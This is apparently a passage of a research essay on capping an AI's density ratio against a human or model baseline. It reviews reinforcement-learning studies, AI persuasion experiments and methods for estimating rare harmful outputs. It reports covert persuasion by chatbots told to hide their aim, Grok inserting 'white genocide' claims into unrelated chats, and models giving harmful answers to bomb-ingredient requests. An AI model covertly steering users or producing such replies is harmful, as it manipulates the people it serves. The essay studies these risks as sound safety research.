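| Scorer | School maths, best-of-n | School maths, penalized | Harder maths, best-of-n | Harder maths, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

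The choice of scorer affected the results far more than the choice of method. The penalty helped most with the weakest scorer, and many of the other differences are within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues also report results at the best penalty weight for each case, which makes their method look slightly better than it is. But wherever best-of-n produced a gain, the penalized system kept nearly all of it, so bounding the density ratio sacrificed almost no usefulness in these tests.

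### Selection with a reliable checker

When a program can check whether an answer is right, researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. This is the accuracy that best-of-k would reach with a perfect checker.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters solved 37.3% of problems on two hard benchmarks in one attempt and 75.2% in 256 attempts. Eight bits of selection (one choice from 256) thus doubled the number of problems solved. The gain for a single problem depends on how often the model solves it. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, 256 attempts will include a correct one 92% of the time, but at a success rate of 0.01% they will do so only 2.5% of the time.

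Some of these successes could be lucky guesses, since the checker tests only the final answer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the written reasoning for the hardest school problems that a model without reinforcement learning had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt contained a sound argument.

These results are the best case for a capped system. Software tests and proof checkers come close to a perfect checker. Nothing comparable exists for a pharmacist's advice, so the figures for flawed scorers are a better guide there.

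### How far trained assistants are from their base models

Most assistants become useful through further training of a base model, rather than through selection among drafts, and no cap limits how far that training moves them from it. The distance between the base model and the assistant suggests how much usefulness a cap would remove.

The distance between a trained model and its base model can be small when measured token by token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a base model of 32 billion parameters with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, the next-token predictions were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Yet replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with a trained version's choices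 raised accuracy towards that version's level, and putting the base model's choices into the trained version's output removed the gain. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, changed many more positions.

Other kinds of training also leave the probabilities of most tokens close to the base model's. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines a small model that had learned from a teacher model. The small model's probability differed from the base model's by a factor of more than 2.7 for 8.5% of the tokens the small model wrote.

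Per-token ratios multiply over a whole text, so even sparse changes add up to a large ratio. If the ratio is 2 at just 100 tokens of a 5,000-token solution (2% of positions), the ratio for the whole solution is about 10^30, far beyond any useful cap.

But the ratio for one exact text greatly overstates what the training achieved. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) describes a competition problem that a base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts and its trained version solved in 105. Correct solutions as a group became only 7.5 times as common. Sampling from the base model until a checker accepted an answer would solve the problem every time, with a density ratio of about 9. This would be more useful than the training, and the bound would still be meaningful.

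Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given reward-model score. A KL penalty did not help, because it had the same effect as stopping training early. The large distances of today's assistants are therefore weak evidence that usefulness requires large density ratios.

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that even an ideally trained model trades reward against probability under the base model. When the model is trained with a KL penalty of weight b, a large sample of its texts whose average reward is higher by b has an average log-probability under the base model that is lower by 1. With b = 0.1, texts that score 0.2 higher are typically about seven times less likely under the base model.

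Training also makes ordinary text less likely. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, rose by more than 4 from Llama-7B to its chat version. For example, a rise from 8 to 12 would make a typical 200-token passage about 10^35 times less likely. A cap allows this because it only limits how much more likely the AI is than the baseline to write a given text. The probability those passages lose must go to other text, but perplexity doesn't show which text gains it.

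### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Selection under a moderate cap could replace training that only makes the base model's own good answers more common, but a capped system has to do without any answers that training creates and the base model would practically never give. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues began a dispute over which of these effects training has, by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

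The base model also gave the trained models' solutions probabilities similar to those of its own more likely answers, although this test covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes models faster at finding solutions the base model can already produce, but adds no new ones. Learning from a stronger teacher model did extend what a model could solve.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept the pattern but dispute that conclusion. During training, their model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass over the training problems, the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while single-attempt accuracy barely changed. When they trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, the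 share solved within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. However, 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1%, so some of the newly solved problems may have been solvable under a density-ratio cap of a few hundred.

The results also depend on how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained model raised accuracy with both one attempt and 32. Accuracy with 32 attempts did not improve when the model had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning without outside exploration can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already produces.

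Yang's re-examination in September 2026 weakened the evidence for the original pattern and then partly restored it. Of nine public models, only one fell behind its base model by a statistically significant margin, and only barely. None did after correction for multiple tests. Length limits distorted many comparisons. At 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of one base model's answers were cut off and counted as wrong, compared with 12.2% for a trained version. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two small trained models fell behind somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, while two larger ones showed no detectable loss. In a further experiment, four versions trained from one base model all fell behind it at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

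The losses came from 2–3% of the problems the base model could solve, on which the trained model settled on one wrong answer. On most other hard problems, it improved several-fold. Results from November 2026 are consistent with this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters gained 2.1 percentage points when given one attempt but lost 3.4 when given 64. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the model's outputs but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors.

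Reinforcement learning seems mostly to raise the probability of answers that the base model already gives, with exceptions that depend on the training method. For the problems in these studies, a density-ratio cap of a few hundred and a good checker would recover most of the benefit of this training. But the models were small by the standards of late 2026, and people already knew the answers to the problems.

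### Results that no human had written

In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. No human had written a proof in the 35 years since. Nobody has measured how likely a person was to write one, but rough figures can indicate how large a density ratio a cap would have to allow.

The mathematicians' failures give only a minimum for the cap an AI would need. If they made 10,000 serious attempts, the chance of success per attempt was probably below 3 in 10,000, and an AI would need a cap of at least 3,300 to give a proof reliably. The necessary cap may be far higher. If a proof needs 30 decisive steps, and an expert would take each one 10% of the time, one attempt in 10^30 succeeds, and the necessary cap is 10^30, or about 100 bits of selection.

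Drawing 10^30 proofs is infeasible, but if a checker could recognize each good step as it came, the system would need only about ten drafts per step, or 300 in all. The finished proof would still have a density ratio of 10^30. Searching step by step makes an improbable text easier to find but doesn't make it more probable, so the number of drafts no longer measures the cap.

At 10^30 the bound is empty for any harm that people cause at a rate anyone could measure. Three weaker guarantees are possible:

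- The system could publish only the verdict. Asked to guess whether the conjecture is true, mathematicians might say yes half the time, so the density ratio of "true" is about 2. A proof checker inside the system could make sure that the verdict is right. Mathematicians would learn one bit and would not see the argument.
- The designer could exempt proofs that a computer has checked and keep the cap on all other text. The checker ensures that a proof is correct, but a correct proof may still help someone to break a cipher, so the exemption needs a separate safety argument.
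- The designer could choose a baseline in which the proof is less rare. Relative to OpenAI's own models, the cap might be small, but the guarantee would then be a multiple of the harm those models do. Relative to what mathematicians would write after another fifty years of work, it might also be small, but nobody can sample that text or measure its harm.

### Whether selection is worth its cost

Jermyn judged in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that selection adds too few bits for the number of drafts it requires. He expected that training bigger models for longer would be a better use of the same computing power. He also saw no net gain in safety, since danger would rise along with capability.

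His arithmetic is right, but the value of a bit varies widely. Eight bits doubled the number of competition problems solved, while thirteen bits with a weak scorer made a model worse at school maths. The computation required is a real drawback, since the system must generate new drafts for every question. One commenter on Jermyn's post suggested avoiding this by training a student model on the selected answers. The student would need only one draw per answer, but the strict cap would be lost because ordinary training does so little to control rare texts.

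The better reply is that the designer can change the baseline. What counts is the product of K, the rarity of good replies, and the baseline harm, because that product is the ceiling on harm at the cap the task requires. These figures are invented for illustration:

| Baseline | Good replies | Baseline harm | Cap needed | Ceiling on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
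| Specialists | 1 in 5 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Stronger model | 1 in 10 | 100 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

Using specialists instead of the public as the reference lowers the ceiling on harm by a factor of 100 and the number of drafts by a factor of 200, even though specialists do twice as much harm per reply. The stronger model needs fewer drafts than the public because its good answers are more common, but its ceiling on harm is no lower, because its harm per reply rose by the same factor that K fell.

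This also changes Jermyn's comparison between selection and bigger models. Chen and colleagues' *The Coverage Principle* shows that training can make good answers less rare in the base model, so a bigger model can be a base for selection as well as an alternative to it. To gain safety from switching to a bigger model, the designer has to show that baseline harm rose by less than K fell, which takes very large samples when the harms are rare.

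A cap may also be meant to reduce usefulness somewhat. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, 2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed goal tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the AI's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. For a pharmacy, where specialists often give good answers, the right limit may leave almost everything customers need. For a problem that no specialist has solved, Jermyn's objection still applies, because no baseline with a known record of harm produces the answer often enough.

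## Evidence from deployed AI on whether human harm rates carry over

A harm rate measured on human writing applies to an AI only if the same text does the same harm whoever sends it, and if the harms of separate texts add up. Experiments suggest that a single message from a stranger does roughly the same harm whether a human or an AI sends it. But harms such as drug shortages and one-sided political advice don't simply add up, because they depend on how many people receive similar text.

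### The same words with a human or an AI label

Researchers test the first condition by showing people identical text and varying only what they say about its author. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and named no author to the rest. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average on a 100-point scale. The shift was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger).

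At the upper end of that interval, the AI label makes the same words about 1.08 times as effective, which would raise the ceiling on harm by only 8%. But this is an average over readers, some of whom may trust machines much more than people. Also, few people have firm views on the topics used.

Live conversations gave similar results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief that they held, and a chatbot argued against it. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs. The drop did not differ significantly between people who thought they were talking to an AI and people who had been told they would talk to an expert. However, only 45% of those told to expect an expert clearly described the expert as human afterwards,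 and 21% suspected an AI.

Readers' knowledge of the sender's purpose may matter more than an AI label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with an AI label. This was a weak test of the label, since at least 98% of participants recognized the chatbot as an AI without it. When participants also read the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them and hide that aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The same sentence can therefore have different effects depending on what readers believe about the sender's motives.

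Studies more often find a penalty for AI labels when they ask readers to rate the text. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated identical advice as less reliable (by 0.28 standard deviations) and less empathic (by 0.27) when it carried an AI label instead of a human one. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), 3,861 British adults saw a news article about universal basic income. An AI label lowered its perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale but did not change support for the policy. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* found no significant effect of an AI label on trust or on readers' intention to act on the information. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of 47 studies of journalism, mostly found either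 no effect on credibility or an effect only under some conditions.

Where a label has an effect, it usually lowers trust. This makes harmful advice less dangerous, because a patient who doubts a machine is less likely to take a wrong dose it recommends. But the patient may also ignore its correct warning to go to hospital. If the harm function counts such omissions, distrust can raise the AI's harm above that of a pharmacist who writes the same words.

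### AI against expert persuaders

An AI can also do more harm than people by writing different texts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants discussed British policy issues by text message without being told whether their partner was human. The table gives each group's average effect relative to a non-political chat, and the AI's lead over that group, both in points on a 100-point scale.

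| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In another experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

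The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The advantage seems to come from the amount of information in the texts, which is consistent with the assumption that harm depends on the text and not the sender. But the experiment changed length and speed together. If a fast reply persuades people more than the same words a minute later, harm also depends on timing, which the density ratio leaves out. A designer could address this by delaying the replies.

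None of these systems had a ratio cap, so the results cannot show how persuasive a capped system would be. Debaters typing against the clock would almost never write a 294-word reply packed with claims, so a strict cap relative to them would make such replies rare. But the general bound on harm would be of little use here, because a multiple of the human rate is informative only for effects that human text seldom has. If harm is the number of points by which a conversation moves someone, the debaters' baseline is 8.3, and a cap of 2 on whole conversations gives a ceiling of 16.6, which is more than the uncapped AI achieved.

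### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in such experiments agree to discuss a set topic, which chatbot users seldom do. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups kept an ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

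Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the effect may be zero.

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in the covert group never saw a mention. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Rarity doesn't explain the whole difference, however, because Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations on users who did encounter the argument, and users whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to make it were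 no more persuaded.

The proof averages harm over the prompts that an AI actually receives, and this experiment shows how much that matters. A laboratory study of persuasion measures harm for only one kind of prompt, so applying its result to every reply would greatly overestimate the total harm. The experiment does not show what a cap would achieve. Remarks for or against a basic income are ordinary human text, so a cap could permit much of what this chatbot wrote. The experiment also does not measure rare, severe harms, for which the bound is most useful.

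The study suggests that the effect of a sender can change with use. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. Users who trusted it before the covert phase moved somewhat more than those who did not, although the difference was not statistically significant. An experiment with one labelled message cannot detect such a change.

### A billion replies a day

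Suppose that an AI sends a billion replies a day under a cap of 10, and that one human reply in a million does harm. The cap then allows 10,000 harmful replies a day. How much worse off this leaves the world depends on what people would have read otherwise:

| AI's actual harm rate | Harmful replies a day | Net change if the AI replaces human replies | Net change if its replies are extra |
|---|---|---|---|
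| Half the human rate | 500 | −500 | +500 |
| The human rate | 1,000 | 0 | +1,000 |
| Ten times the human rate | 10,000 | +9,000 | +10,000 |

At the ceiling, the choice of column hardly matters, because the AI does much more harm than it displaces. If the AI is about as harmful as people or slightly safer, the choice determines whether it does any net harm. The alternatives to asking the AI are probably mixed. Some users would have asked a pharmacist, others would have read a web page, and many would have asked nobody. Hackenburg and colleagues regard how much AI persuasion displaces other persuasion as an open question. Where the alternative was no answer, a fair comparison also has to include the harm of going without one, such as the harm from a patient guessing the dose.

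Societies are used to a certain total amount of harm from human text, as well as a certain rate. If a country's pharmacists answer a million questions a day and one answer in a million causes an incident, its hospitals are used to one incident a day. An AI that answers a billion questions a day at the same rate causes 1,000. No cap on the density ratio can prevent this, since the cap cannot go below 1. With a cap of 10, guaranteeing at most ten incidents a day over a billion replies would require a baseline of one incident per billion replies.

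### Harms that do not add up across texts

Even when the expected number of harmful replies stays the same, their timing can change. Suppose a million patients a day ask pharmacists about a certain drug, and 1% of pharmacists answer wrongly. About 10,000 patients a day then get a wrong answer. An AI might draw one reply from the same distribution each morning and send it to all million patients. The density ratio is 1, each patient still has a 1% chance of a wrong answer, and the long-run average is still 10,000 wrong answers a day. But now a million patients get a wrong answer on one day in a hundred, and none do on the other days. Hospitals that can treat 20,000 poisonings a day would cope with the pharmacists' errors but not with the AI's. Drawing a fresh reply for each patient solves this problem, provided the developer does not store and reuse replies to save money.

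Fresh draws do not help with harms that begin only above some threshold. The proof assumes that the harm of a reply depends only on the prompt and the text, but here it also depends on how many similar replies other people receive. Suppose a drug runs out if more than 10% of patients stock up on it. Pharmacists advise 2% of patients to do so, and there is never a shortage. Under a cap of 10, an AI could give this advice to 20% of patients and cause a shortage every time, if they follow it. Because the pharmacists' advice never led to a shortage, its measured harm is zero, so the bound on the AI's harm, which is ten times that figure, is also zero.

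Treating all the replies together as one very long text restores the bound, but the cap then has to cover the whole collection, as it does for repeated replies within one conversation. Keeping a million independent replies within a joint cap of 100 limits each reply's ratio to about 1.000005, so the AI has to stay so close to human writers that it has almost no room to be more useful than they are.

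Political influence raises a similar problem, because human arguments partly cancel out. If human advisers are evenly split on a question, a cap of 2 lets an AI favour the same side in every conversation. Suppose that 1% of voters have one conversation as persuasive as the open one that Velez and colleagues tested. The human advisers would barely change the overall result, but the AI would move it by about 0.2 percentage points, which could decide a very close vote. This estimate is generous, because Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarized issues. They also report that requests for a voting recommendation made up only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. That rate would still produce about 100,000 requests per billion conversations.

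A cap protects against crude attempts to steer many users at once. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Hardly anyone answers a question about baseball that way, so a strict cap relative to human replies would have made these answers very rare. The cap would not catch a subtle slant that many people share, but such a slant is easy to measure. A sample of 1,000 answers is enough to distinguish an AI that favours one side 60% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors check for changes by comparing a chatbot's responses to the same prompts over time.

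### How researchers measure rare harmful outputs

Severe harms are much harder to measure because a sample may contain no examples of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get past the models' training. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one answer that another model judged harmful.

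| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For the single answer, the researchers always took the model's most probable next token. For the 10,000, they drew tokens at random.

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed to estimate a rare harm rate. Researchers draw from a second distribution in which harmful outputs are more common, then weight each output by its density ratio to correct for the change. For example, if an altered model gives a harmful reply 20% of the time, and the original gives the same reply 2,000 times less often, the original's rate is one in 10,000. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried an early version on models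 with one to four layers. They estimated how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular next token. They used about four billion runs per model and type of input to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With about 65,000 runs, importance sampling gave better estimates than both ordinary sampling and a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activity.

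The 2026 study applied the idea to whole answers by altering the models' internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then correcting for the alteration. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and overall it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Rewording a request could greatly change its risk. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but 19% for one paraphrase. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of low risk across the prompts that users will actually send. The method requires access to the model's weights and depends on an automatic judge. Estimates far below one in 10,000 are harder to trust, because the ordinary sampling used as a check does not cover probabilities that low.

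In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove lower bounds on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. Their algorithm searches the tree of possible continuations for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. The search may miss some harmful continuations, so the true probability is at least this sum. For a request for bomb ingredients, they proved that a version of Llama 3.2 gives a harmful answer with a probability of at least about 1 in 2.4 million. The upper bound, from ordinary sampling, was 5.2%, more than 100,000 times higher. Across their tests, the upper bounds ranged from about 4% to 28%.

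### Whether such estimates can check a claimed multiple

A proven lower bound on an AI's rate of harmful replies can refute a claim that this rate is at most some multiple of the human rate. If pharmacists answered some request harmfully once in a billion replies, a cap of 100 times the human rate would allow the AI to do so once in 10 million. A proof that the AI does so at least once in 2.4 million replies would show that it exceeds the cap.

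Confirming that an AI's harm rate stays within some multiple of the human rate is harder because it requires an upper bound on the AI's rate. If the human rate is one in a million and the cap is 10 times that, the AI can give at most one harmful reply in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that it stays below this limit, testers would need about 300,000 replies with no harmful ones, on prompts that represent actual use. Importance sampling, using a model altered to make harm more common, could reduce that number, but its estimate may be too low if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harm that the original does. Testers would still have to measure the human rate by direct counting, because they can't alter people in this way.

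When the baseline is a reference model, the designer can check the cap by computing the density ratios of sampled replies, without judging whether any reply is harmful. If a million sampled replies contain no violation, the designer can be 95% confident that the AI breaks the cap in at most about three replies per million. If each reply can cause at most one incident, these violations add at most about three incidents per million replies to a ceiling of ten. The ceiling depends on the reference model's rate of harm, which researchers can estimate by importance sampling because they have that model's weights.
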